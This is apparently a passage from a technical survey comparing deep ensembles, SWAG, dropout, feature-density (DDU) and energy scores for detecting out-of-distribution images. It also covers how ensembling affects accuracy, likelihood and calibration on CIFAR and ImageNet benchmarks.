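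Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine OOD datasets. On iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, the predictive entropy of a single network had an AUROC of 0.896 and an FPR@95 of 59%. (The paper doesn't state which class counts as positive. Under the more common convention, 59% of the iNaturalist images pass as familiar.)

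Suppose this classifier receives 10,000 images, of which 100 come from iNaturalist. It flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar images and 41 of the 100 unfamiliar ones, so 92% of the flagged images are familiar. Some of those are ambiguous and worth checking anyway. Still, even with an AUROC of 0.9, a classifier's flags can be fairly unreliable when unfamiliar images are rare.

### The original deep ensemble tests

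Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on one set of classes and measured their predictive entropy on another. They trained a small fully connected network on the MNIST digits and tested it on letters from NotMNIST, a dataset of images in the same format. A convolutional network was trained on the house numbers in SVHN and tested on the objects in CIFAR-10. For the third test, they trained on the dog classes of ImageNet and tested on the other classes.

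On the digits, the predictions of both the ensemble and MC dropout correctly had low entropy. On the letters, entropy rose as more networks were averaged, much faster for the ensemble than for dropout. Dropout's entropy distribution still peaked near zero, so it was labelling some letters as digits with high confidence. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a handwritten 1. Results on the SVHN test were similar, and in the dog test the uncertainty estimates for other classes improved as the ensemble grew.

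The paper reports these results as histograms of entropy and gives neither AUROC nor FPR@95. Averaging never pushes entropy below the members' average on any image, so some rise on the letters was guaranteed. Detection depends on whether entropy rises more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Doubling the entropy of every image, for example, would make the histogram for the letters look impressive without changing the AUROC. The low entropy on the digits makes such a uniform rise unlikely for MNIST, but the histograms don't show how many letters a given threshold would catch.

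Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also ran a test closer to how confidence is used in making decisions. They mixed digits with letters, kept only the predictions above a confidence threshold and counted every letter as an error. Dropout had low accuracy even at high thresholds, and the ensemble was much more accurate. Accuracy in this test depends on the share of letters in the mix, so it can be used to rank methods within one experiment but can't be compared across papers.

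Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues reported the missing detection rates in a later paper, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They trained Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and averaged their results over 25 runs. With predictive entropy as the score, an ensemble of five networks had a higher AUROC than a single network in all five pairings of training and OOD data. The gains were not large, ranging from 0.014 to 0.033.

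### SWAG on held-out classes

Maddox and colleagues tested SWAG by training a Wide ResNet on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then running it on test images of all ten. They sorted the predictive entropies into bins and measured how much the histogram of the five known classes differed from that of the five unknown ones. If $p_b$ and $q_b$ are the shares of known and unknown images in bin $b$, the separation score is the symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence:

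$$D = \sum_b (p_b - q_b) \ln \frac{p_b}{q_b}$$

It is zero for identical histograms and grows as they move apart.

| Method | Separation score |
|---|---|
| SWAG | 3.31 |
| SGD (ordinary training) | 3.14 |
| MC dropout | 3.04 |
| SGD with temperature scaling | 2.98 |
| SWAG with diagonal covariance only | 2.27 |
| SWA | 1.68 |

SWAG beat ordinary training by only 0.17, or about 5%. The paper describes SWAG and dropout as the best methods on this measure, although ordinary training did better than dropout. The table does not include a deep ensemble.

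Using SWA's average weights roughly halved the separation, and SWAG's sampling around those weights restored it. SWAG owes most of its accuracy on ordinary test images to the mean, but the restored separation depended on the covariance, including its low-rank part. A user who keeps only the SWA network to save computation may therefore gain accuracy but lose detection ability.

The separation score is a weak substitute for AUROC because it ignores which group of images has higher entropy. If 90% of the known images fall in a low-entropy bin and 90% of the unknown images fall in a high-entropy bin, with the rest in the opposite bins, the score is 3.52 and the AUROC is 0.90. If the two groups swap places, so that the unknown images have lower entropy, the AUROC drops to 0.10 but the score is still 3.52. The score also changes with the choice of bins.

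In *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation*, Mitros and Mac Namee (2019) repeated the test with three network designs and three datasets, again holding out half the classes.

| Network and data | Separation, plain | Separation, SWAG | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.95 | 2.38 | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 5.64 | 5.06 | 97.1% | 96.8% |
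| VGG-16, Fashion-MNIST | 1.52 | 2.06 | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| PreResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 4.24 | 1.81 | 93.6% | 93.1% |
| PreResNet-164, SVHN | 3.38 | 3.34 | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| PreResNet-164, Fashion-MNIST | 1.63 | 1.50 | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 2.18 | 2.78 | 94.0% | 95.1% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, SVHN | 3.05 | 3.65 | 97.4% | 98.0% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, Fashion-MNIST | 1.20 | 1.67 | 97.2% | 97.2% |

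SWAG separated the classes better than the plain network in four of the nine cases, including all three with Wide ResNet-28-10, the design that Maddox and colleagues used. Dropout also did better than the plain network in only four. Mitros and Mac Namee conclude that their results favour the Bayesian methods overall, but these counts don't support that. In eight of the nine cases, SWAG's separation and accuracy both rose or both fell relative to the plain network, so SWAG may simply have trained well in some settings and badly in others.

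The baseline also differs between the two papers, with a plain Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 scoring 3.14 in one and 2.18 in the other. Different choices of held-out classes may explain part of this gap, but when two versions of the same test differ by nearly 1, a lead of 0.17 is weak evidence of a real advantage.

### SWAG's AUROC on other datasets

The best results for SWAG come from Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee (2020), in *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*. They trained Wide ResNet-28-10 on four datasets, each time using three others as OOD data, including LSUN bedroom pictures. They scored each image by predictive entropy. The table gives accuracy and the AUROC averaged over the three OOD sets.

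| Training data | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, dropout | Accuracy, SWAG | AUROC, plain | AUROC, dropout | AUROC, SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 0.883 | 0.927 | 0.952 |
| SVHN | 96.7% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 0.936 | 0.942 | 0.959 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95.3% | 95.4% | 93.8% | 0.930 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 78.4% | 78.6% | 0.790 | 0.810 | 0.888 |

SWAG beat the plain network in 11 of the 12 pairings, by 0.056 on average. Its accuracy was also higher on every dataset except Fashion-MNIST, where it was 1.5 points lower. Mitros and colleagues therefore judged SWAG the best compromise of the methods they tested. Another method detected OOD images slightly better on some scores, but it needed OOD images during training and reached only 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

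With CIFAR-10 as training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, SWAG had an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.863 for the plain network. This gain of 0.056 from one training run would be larger than the 0.027 that Mukhoti and colleagues measured for five networks of the same design. Part of the difference is due to the weaker baseline in the SWAG comparison. Mukhoti and colleagues' plain network had an AUROC of 0.894, and their ensemble's 0.921 is about the same as SWAG's result. The SWAG comparison also doesn't include an SWA network or report variation between training runs.

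Another reason for caution is that something in the same paper's evaluation probably made the task too easy, at least in one experiment. The paper tested defences against adversarial examples, and with one of them the plain CIFAR-10 network reached an AUROC of 0.999 against CIFAR-100. These two datasets are hard to tell apart. In OpenOOD v1.5, the best of nearly 40 methods averaged 0.948 on CIFAR-100 and a similar dataset, even though it had trained on extra outlier images.

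Mitros and colleagues also measured how well entropy detects adversarial images. SWAG had an AUROC of 0.738 and the plain network 0.137. A value that far below 0.5 means the plain network was more certain about the altered images than the clean ones. SWAG's uncertainty was therefore better at detecting the altered images, but its predictions were no more robust, as it classified fewer than 1% of those images correctly.

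SWAG is worth trying on this evidence, but users need to test it on their own network and data. Jordahn and colleagues also found that the best approximate Bayesian method for out-of-distribution detection depends on the network and the data.

### Mutual information, entropy and energy

In theory, mutual information should be the ideal score for an ensemble, because members have no shared reason to agree on images that the training data say nothing about. Xia and Bouganis tested this with an ensemble of five ResNet-50s. They compared it with predictive entropy, with the average entropy of the individual members and with energy, a score computed from the logits:

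$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Small logits mean high energy, which suggests an unfamiliar image. Energy contains information that softmax discards. For a two-class network, the logits (10, 0) and (2, −8) produce the same probabilities and therefore the same entropy, but their energies are about −10 and −2.

| Score | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR@95 | FPR@95, iNaturalist | AUROC, similar classes |
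|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy | 0.860 | 62.1% | 59.2% | 0.782 |
| One network, energy | 0.886 | 47.7% | 46.2% | 0.760 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.882 | 58.0% | 57.2% | 0.797 |
| Ensemble, average member entropy | 0.881 | 57.5% | 52.3% | 0.798 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.835 | 78.8% | 90.1% | 0.779 |
| Ensemble, average energy | 0.902 | 43.4% | 40.1% | 0.776 |

The means cover all nine OOD datasets, and the last column covers ImageNet classes that resemble the 200 known ones.

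Mutual information did worse than the entropy of a single network, even though it used five networks. Xia and Bouganis report that its FPR@95 was 30–40 percentage points higher on some datasets. On iNaturalist, it missed 90% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 59% for the single network's entropy.

Mutual information measures how much the ensemble members disagree, and it can be high only if each member is confident. Most unfamiliar images left all five members unsure, so their average entropy was high, which limited their mutual information. A familiar but ambiguous image can have much higher mutual information if the members confidently choose different classes. Among images with the same average entropy, mutual information had nearly the same distribution for familiar and unfamiliar images. It also varied much less than average entropy, so predictive entropy, the sum of the two, performed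 almost the same as average entropy alone.

ImageNet-O was an exception because mutual information detected it best. This dataset consists of unfamiliar images selected because a trained ResNet classified them confidently. Members that predict confidently can disagree more strongly, and mutual information measures that disagreement. Mukhoti and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet-O with ensembles of three ResNet-50s, where the AUROC was 0.624 for mutual information and 0.603 for predictive entropy.

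Mutual information can also outperform predictive entropy when ambiguous images are common. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with active learning, in which a network repeatedly chooses training images for a person to label. They offered it 1,000 clear digits hidden among 60,000 ambiguous ones. Predictive entropy kept selecting ambiguous digits, which teach the network little, and mutual information led to clearly higher accuracy. The gap was smaller when the pool contained only clear digits. The ensemble reached 90% accuracy with 155 labelled digits using mutual information and 185 using predictive entropy. Standard OOD benchmarks contain relatively few ambiguous images, so they favour predictive entropy more than an application with many such images might.

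### The ensemble as an average of detectors

Ensembles detect unfamiliar images better than single networks, even if disagreement among their members is a poor signal. Xia and Bouganis suggest that this is because each member is itself a detector, and averaging several detectors cancels some of their errors.

Consider two familiar images, $a$ and $b$, and two unfamiliar ones, $c$ and $d$:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | AUROC |
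|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Member 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

Each member ranks a different pair of images in the wrong order, so their average ranks every pair correctly. The differences between members help here even though the score doesn't measure their disagreement.

Jensen's inequality formalizes this argument. If we rescale each member's score to between 0 and 1 and treat it as the probability that an image is unfamiliar, the averaged detector's NLL is no higher than the average NLL of its members, just as with an ensemble of classifiers. The guarantee doesn't extend to AUROC, which depends on how the images are ranked, because averaging can make the ranking worse.

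If this explanation is right, an ensemble should average whichever score works best for a single network, and the energy results support this. Averaging energy over five members raised the mean AUROC from 0.886 to 0.902. In the stream of 10,000 images described above, the ensemble's average energy would detect 60 of the 100 iNaturalist images instead of 41.

In the table, one network scored by energy had a slightly higher mean AUROC than an ensemble of five scored by predictive entropy, and a much lower FPR@95. Switching from entropy, the standard score, to energy may therefore improve detection more than training four extra networks. But for classes similar to the known ones, energy had a lower AUROC than entropy, both for one network and for five.

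### Whether a larger network would do as well

An ensemble is more accurate than its members, and more accurate networks may handle unfamiliar images better even without ensembling. Showing that ensembling itself helps therefore requires comparing an ensemble with a single network that performs equally well on familiar images. Abe and colleagues made this comparison in a 2022 paper and found no advantage for the ensemble.

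They began with the uncertainty estimates, using a quadratic measure in place of entropy:

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k)^2$$

The ensemble's $U$ equals the average of its members' $U$ values plus the variance of their predictions, summed over classes. For example, if two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their $U$ values are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The variance of their predictions is 0.08, so the ensemble's $U$ is 0.34 + 0.08 = 0.42.

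Abe and colleagues measured the variance between members' predictions in ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. As earlier work had reported, it was higher on shifted test images than on ordinary ones. But when they compared only images with the same average member uncertainty, the difference was either a few percentage points or not statistically significant. The members' disagreement therefore adds little information beyond their individual uncertainties.

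Abe and colleagues next asked whether ensembles lose less performance on shifted images than expected. For single networks, performance on ordinary images largely predicts performance on shifted ones. They fitted this relation to 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, then added ensembles of four networks, which fell on the same line. When they fitted separate accuracy lines for single networks and ensembles, the coefficients differed by 1% at most. Ensembles showed no advantage on NLL, the Brier score or a squared version of calibration error either. They could not run this test with ECE, because a network's ECE on ordinary images poorly predicts its ECE on shifted ones.

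The wider network that matched an ensemble of four ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 also matched it on a newly collected version of the test set, where both had a Brier score of about 0.210. The per-image improvements of the wider network and the ensemble over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

All the shifted images in this study show known classes, so the study does not measure how well unknown classes are detected. Xia and Bouganis partly fill this gap, because they found the same pattern in how much the ensemble members disagreed on images from unknown classes. But they did not compare their ensemble with a larger single network.

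*Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) compares an ensemble of three DenseNet-121 networks with one ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a similar total number of weights on each side. With GradNorm, a score computed from gradients, the single ResNet-50 was generally better on all the OOD sets. With the other scores the ensemble was better, most of all with RankFeat, which removes the dominant component of a network's features before scoring. That large advantage doesn't mean much, because RankFeat was close to chance with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, with an AUROC of 0.510 on near-OOD data and 0.539 on far-OOD data. The ensemble and the single network also used different network designs, which may matter more than the number of networks.

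Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve an existing classifier, since finding and training a single network that matches an ensemble can be difficult. They dispute the belief that disagreement among an ensemble's members provides a kind of safety that a better single network would lack. The evidence for this objection is strong for corrupted or re-collected images of known classes, but only suggestive for unknown classes.

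### Feature density instead of an ensemble

A single network can also detect unfamiliar images by checking whether their features resemble those of the training images. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, does this in four steps:

1. Train one network with residual connections and spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input.
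2. Run the training images through it and collect the feature vector $h(x)$ that the last convolutional layer produces for each.
3. Compute the mean $\mu_y$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_y$ of the features for every class $y$.
4. Score a new image by its density under the resulting mixture of Gaussians, and flag it if the density is low.

The density is

$$q(h) = \sum_{y=1}^{K} q(y)\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_y, \Sigma_y)$$

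where $q(y)$ is the share of training images in class $y$. The softmax probabilities remain available for classification and for spotting ambiguous images.

The first step guards against feature collapse, in which the network maps an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one. Residual connections and spectral normalisation encourage distances between features to stay roughly in proportion to distances between images:

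$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \le \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert \le K_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

The lower bound keeps different images apart, and the upper bound keeps the features from reacting too strongly to small changes.

Mukhoti and colleagues also argue against relying on one network's entropy. Suppose an ensemble has a predictive entropy of 1.0 for each of two images, but the mutual information is 0.6 for the first and 0.1 for the second, which means the ensemble treats the first as less familiar. The members' average entropy is then 0.4 for the first image and 0.9 for the second, so at least one member must be less uncertain about the first. Anyone who trained only that member and relied on its entropy would wrongly rank the second image as less familiar.

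The table compares AUROC for Wide ResNet-28-10. The single network and the ensemble of five use predictive entropy.

| Training data | OOD data | Single network | DDU | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.795 |
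| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.831 | 0.830 |

DDU matched or beat the ensemble at detection in four of the five pairings with a fifth as many networks, but it was less accurate. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 80.3% for the single network, 81.0% for DDU and 82.8% for the ensemble, which also had the lowest ECE after temperature scaling. An ensemble improves both classification and detection, while DDU's feature density mainly improves detection.

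On ImageNet-O, a ResNet-50 with DDU had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.624 for a three-network ensemble using the better of its two scores. A single network's entropy was near chance at 0.514. The dataset favours DDU because its images were selected to make softmax confidence fail.

DDU depends heavily on the network design. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU reached only 0.543 on ImageNet-O, while the ensemble reached 0.606. An older method, which fits Gaussians with one shared covariance matrix to the features of ordinary networks, also performed poorly in OpenOOD v1.5, with a near-OOD AUROC of 0.587 for CIFAR-100 and 0.554 for ImageNet. Feature density therefore does not work reliably with every trained classifier.

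Separate covariance matrices for each class take up a lot of memory when there are many classes. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the matrices for 1,000 classes have about 4.2 billion entries, over 100 times the number of weights in the network. The estimates can also be unreliable. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, too few to determine a full covariance matrix for the 640 features of Wide ResNet-28-10 without regularisation.

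### Results on OpenOOD v1.5

Many of the tests above use different OOD datasets and training recipes. OpenOOD v1.5 standardizes both. Zhang and colleagues removed images that overlap with the known classes, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet, and trained each CIFAR network three times. They also supplied separate OOD validation images with classes that don't appear in the OOD test sets. Earlier researchers had often tuned their detectors on the test images, which makes results look better than they would be in use.

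The main results of OpenOOD v1.5 show how well a single network can detect images unlike its training data using other methods, but they don't include deep ensembles or SWAG. The table gives some of these results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 95.1% |
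| The same with temperature scaling | 0.881 | 0.910 | 95.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 95.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 94.6% |

Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of its nearest training images. It beat softmax confidence on both groups of OOD data without changing the network. Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain on a separate set of unfamiliar images, was well ahead on near-OOD data. LogitNorm, which changes the training loss but uses no outliers, reached 0.923 and 0.967. Softmax confidence is a fairly easy baseline to beat, so a test of an ensemble's detection on CIFAR-10 should include such methods.

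Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best on every dataset. Nearest-neighbour distance did well on CIFAR-10, but its near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet was 0.711, below the 0.760 of plain softmax confidence. ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer, did poorly on CIFAR-10 (0.753) but beat softmax confidence on ImageNet (0.782). A baseline that beats a new detector on CIFAR-10 may therefore lose to it on ImageNet.

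Temperature scaling, which is meant for calibration, raised the far-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence on ImageNet from 0.852 to 0.876. It never changes the predicted class, but with three or more classes it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. For example, images with logits (10, 9, 0) and (1.8, 0, 0) have confidences of 0.73 and 0.75 at a temperature of 1, but 0.62 and 0.55 at a temperature of 2. A fair test of an ensemble's detection should therefore compare it with a single network that also has a fitted temperature.

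Better data augmentation can also help about as much as an ensemble. On ImageNet, training one ResNet-50 with AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of each image, raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH from 0.782 to 0.822 and accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%. In tests by Xia and Bouganis, going from one network to five raised the mean AUROC of the energy score by 0.016. The datasets differ, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. A user can also combine the two approaches by ensembling networks trained with AugMix.

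## Whether better detection costs in-distribution performance

The claim that better OOD detection harms in-distribution performance can mean any of three things:

1. Better detection lowers clean accuracy.
2. Better detection raises NLL.
3. Better detection worsens calibration.

Lost calibration is easier to repair than lost accuracy. If an ensemble becomes underconfident, its NLL and ECE get worse but its accuracy stays the same. Fitting a single temperature may fix much of this problem, but it cannot recover lost accuracy.

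The most direct evidence on deep ensembles and SWAG supports the claims about NLL and calibration, but only for large ensembles. It mostly contradicts the claim about accuracy.

### Twenty members with and without local spread

Jordahn and colleagues compared plain deep ensembles with ensembles that add a distribution over weights around each member. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 30 networks from different random initializations, then fitted SWAG and a last-layer Laplace approximation to each one. They drew 30 random ensembles of each size (2, 5, 10 and 20 members) from this pool. The ensembles with weight distributions averaged the predictions of 200 sampled networks, divided evenly among the members.

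The first table is for Wide ResNet-16-4 on CIFAR-100. SWA means that each member is its SWA solution, with no sampling.

| Members | Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | 73.6% | 1.022 | 6.6% |
| 1 | SWA | 73.9% | 1.002 | 5.8% |
| 1 | SWAG | 74.4% | 0.960 | 2.0% |
| 1 | Laplace | 73.5% | 0.997 | 2.5% |
| 20 | Plain | 79.2% | 0.755 | 4.9% |
| 20 | SWA | 79.2% | 0.754 | 5.0% |
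| 20 | SWAG | 79.4% | 0.772 | 7.9% |
| 20 | Laplace | 79.2% | 0.779 | 8.2% |

The second is for the larger Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

| Members | Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | 94.7% | 0.215 | 3.3% |
| 1 | SWA | 95.3% | 0.191 | 3.0% |
| 1 | SWAG | 95.2% | 0.146 | 0.6% |
| 1 | Laplace | 94.7% | 0.187 | 1.6% |
| 20 | Plain | 96.1% | 0.120 | 0.7% |
| 20 | SWA | 96.0% | 0.130 | 1.1% |
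| 20 | SWAG | 95.8% | 0.127 | 0.9% |
| 20 | Laplace | 96.1% | 0.127 | 1.7% |

For a single network, SWAG improved accuracy, NLL and ECE on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In ensembles of 20 members, it raised accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 and lowered it by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10. In a third setting, Wide ResNet-16-4 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 95.4% with or without SWAG. NLL and ECE got worse in all three settings. NLL rose by 0.017, 0.007 and 0.004, respectively, while the increase in ECE was large only on CIFAR-100.

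With 20 members, the Laplace approximation left accuracy unchanged in all three settings but made both NLL and ECE worse.

Using SWAG raises an ensemble's NLL about as much as removing half of its members. On CIFAR-100, a SWAG ensemble of 20 had an NLL of 0.772, and a plain ensemble of ten had 0.770. On CIFAR-10, a SWAG ensemble of 20 had about the same NLL as a plain ensemble of eight to ten, depending on the network.

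For Wide ResNet-28-10, SWAG's higher NLL probably comes from replacing the plain members with SWA solutions, not from sampling around those solutions. Even without sampling, the 20 SWA solutions had an NLL of 0.130, compared with 0.120 for the plain members and 0.127 for SWAG. The comparison is inexact because Jordahn and colleagues tuned the learning rates of SWA and SWAG separately, so the two methods don't share exactly the same centres.

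The reported standard errors for ensembles of 20 are below 0.0005 on the CIFAR measures, which is probably too small because two random ensembles of 20 from a pool of 30 share about 13 members on average. But the direction of the effect is consistent. When Jordahn and colleagues ranked five methods across all their datasets, including one of text and one of molecules, plain ensembles of 20 had the best average rank for NLL (2.2, compared with 3.1 for SWAG). The average ranks for accuracy were nearly the same, all between 2.8 and 3.2.

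They also checked whether the result depends on their unusual normalisation layer by repeating the Laplace experiment with batch normalisation. With 20 members on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 81.0% with and without the local spread, but the spread raised NLL from 0.672 to 0.708 and ECE from 2.8% to 8.4%. They didn't repeat the SWAG experiment with batch normalisation.

### How much detection improved

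Jordahn and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with images from SVHN and the other CIFAR dataset. They published AUROC only in plots, so the size of the gain in detection can't be compared precisely with the loss in in-distribution performance.

In small ensembles, local spread improved both AUROC and in-distribution likelihood, so there was no trade-off. With 10 or 20 members, local spread still improved AUROC but worsened likelihood. Jordahn and colleagues call the remaining advantage in detection very small.

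That advantage may be even smaller for a user. The plots connect each plain ensemble to the version with local spread that had the highest AUROC, and that version differed across datasets and networks. Someone who must choose a method before seeing the unfamiliar images won't always choose the best one.

Two other methods in these experiments, MC dropout and a variational method called IVON, reduced accuracy more clearly. When well tuned, ensembles using either method also detected unfamiliar data better than plain ensembles. But with 20 members on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 77.6% with dropout and 78.2% with IVON, compared with 79.2% for the plain ensemble. With Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.0% with IVON, compared with 96.1% for the plain ensemble. Both methods change how the members are trained, while SWAG and the Laplace approximation start from finished networks. The lost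 accuracy may therefore come from weaker members and not from the averaging that helps detection.

### Why calibrated members make an underconfident ensemble

This loss of calibration arises because an ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. Wu and Gales used this to show that an ensemble can't improve on its members' accuracy while keeping their calibration.

Let $A$ and $C$ be the ensemble's accuracy and average confidence over a test set, and let $\bar A$ and $\bar C$ be the averages for its members. The inequality for confidence gives $C \le \bar C$. If the members are calibrated overall, then $\bar C = \bar A$, and so

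$$A - C \;\ge\; A - \bar A$$

The left side is how underconfident the ensemble is, and the right side is how much more accurate it is than its members. If calibrated members are 74% accurate and their ensemble is 79% accurate, the ensemble's average confidence can't exceed 74%, so it is underconfident by at least five points. ECE can't be smaller than this overall gap.

This fits the difference between the two datasets. On CIFAR-100, a single SWAG solution had 74.4% accuracy and 2.0% ECE, so its average confidence was at most 76.4%. The ensemble of 20 had 79.4% accuracy, so it had to be underconfident by at least 3.0 points, and its measured ECE was 7.9%. With Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, going from one SWAG solution to 20 raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. The same calculation does not imply underconfidence there, and the ECE stayed below 1%.

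Plain networks avoid part of the problem because they start out overconfident. On CIFAR-100, their ensemble was best calibrated with just two members:

| Members | NLL, plain | NLL, SWAG | ECE, plain | ECE, SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 0.960 | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.863 | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.802 | 3.4% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.782 | 4.4% | 7.3% |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.772 | 4.9% | 7.9% |

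ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. But averaging lowers confidence, so most likely two plain members cancel most of the original overconfidence and further members make the ensemble underconfident. SWAG had already removed most of the overconfidence from each network, so its ensembles become underconfident with fewer members. NLL kept falling because the benefit of higher accuracy outweighed the growing calibration error.

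Wu and Gales observed the same effect directly in deep ensembles on CIFAR-100. After they calibrated each member with its own temperature, the LeNet, DenseNet and Wide ResNet ensembles were all underconfident. The best temperature for the ensemble was consistently lower than the best for its members.

Wu and Gales fitted the temperature after averaging the members' predictions, as Rahaman and Thiery propose. This lowered the Wide ResNet ensemble's ECE from 3.2% to 1.8% and its NLL from 0.623 to 0.612, with accuracy unchanged at 83.45%. For one of the DenseNet ensembles, it lowered ECE from 2.5% to 1.8% but raised NLL from 0.670 to 0.685. NLL could rise because Wu and Gales chose the temperature that minimised ECE. Fitting the temperature to NLL would avoid this.

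Jordahn and colleagues cite this work as a possible explanation for their results, but their tables contain no ensemble with a temperature fitted after averaging. Some of the performance drop they measured is therefore probably removable. We can estimate how much by treating each CIFAR-100 ensemble of 20 as a two-class classifier with constant confidence that is underconfident by its whole ECE. Under the formula that splits NLL into a hit-rate part and a calibration part, underconfidence then accounts for 0.016 of the SWAG ensemble's NLL and 0.007 of the plain ensemble's. The difference of about 0.010 is more than half of the 0.017 gap in NLL between them. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that fitting a temperature to both ensembles would be worth testing.

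### Shrinking the spread

Jordahn and colleagues also tested whether the local spread was too wide for an ensemble. They multiplied every member's covariance matrix by the same factor $\lambda$, between 0.001 and 1, and measured the likelihood of Wide ResNet-16-4 ensembles on both CIFAR datasets. The members keep their individually tuned spread at $\lambda = 1$ and have almost none at $\lambda = 0.001$, where a SWAG ensemble behaves like an ensemble of SWA solutions.

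Reducing the spread improved likelihood in nearly every case. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, some intermediate values of $\lambda$ did better than both the full spread and the plain ensemble. This advantage was clearest with five or ten members and shrank as the ensemble grew.

A simple model shows why the best spread might depend on ensemble size. Suppose that the predictions of networks sampled around one member have variance $W$, and that the members' average predictions vary between training runs with variance $B$. The expected variance among all the networks in an ensemble of $M$ members is then

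$$W + B\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)$$

Suppose also that likelihood is best when this total is 5, and that $B$ is 4. A network tuned alone needs $W = 5$, because there is no variation between members. If ten members keep that value, the total is 8.6, far above 5. The best $W$ is 1.4 for ten members and 1.2 for 20. If $B$ were 6, the total for ten members would exceed 5 even without any local spread, so the best $W$ would be zero.

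The model assumes that the best total is the same for every ensemble size, which may not be true. But it explains how individual tuning can produce too much spread, and why a small amount may still help. Jordahn and colleagues suggest tuning the members jointly, which would address the same problem.

Part of the gain over the plain ensemble comes from the SWA solutions. With ten members on CIFAR-10, SWA, which removes SWAG's spread entirely, had the lowest NLL at 0.137, compared with 0.143 for the plain ensemble and 0.145 for SWAG.

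The shrinking experiment measured only in-distribution likelihood, so Jordahn and colleagues don't report whether the small gain in AUROC remains at a lower $\lambda$. If it does, the trade-off may mostly reflect poor tuning, but if the gain disappears along with the spread, the trade-off is real.

### Accuracy and detection usually rise together

Most of the ensembles in these experiments differ little in accuracy. Studies that compare networks over a wide range of accuracy generally find that the more accurate ones also detect unfamiliar images better.

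*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on some of a dataset's classes and tested whether they could recognise images from the remaining classes as unknown. Across three detection methods and several small benchmarks, accuracy and AUROC had a 0.95 correlation. This figure overstates the link, because the benchmarks range from handwritten digits to TinyImageNet photographs, and an easy dataset raises both numbers.

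Their ImageNet comparison is more informative because every network classified the same 1,000 classes. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes that resemble the known ones and 0.63 for classes that don't. Within the ResNet family it was at least 0.99 for both groups.

They also improved one small network step by step on TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. They used the largest logit as the detection score throughout.

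| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, basic recipe | 64.3% | 0.696 |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 0.748 |
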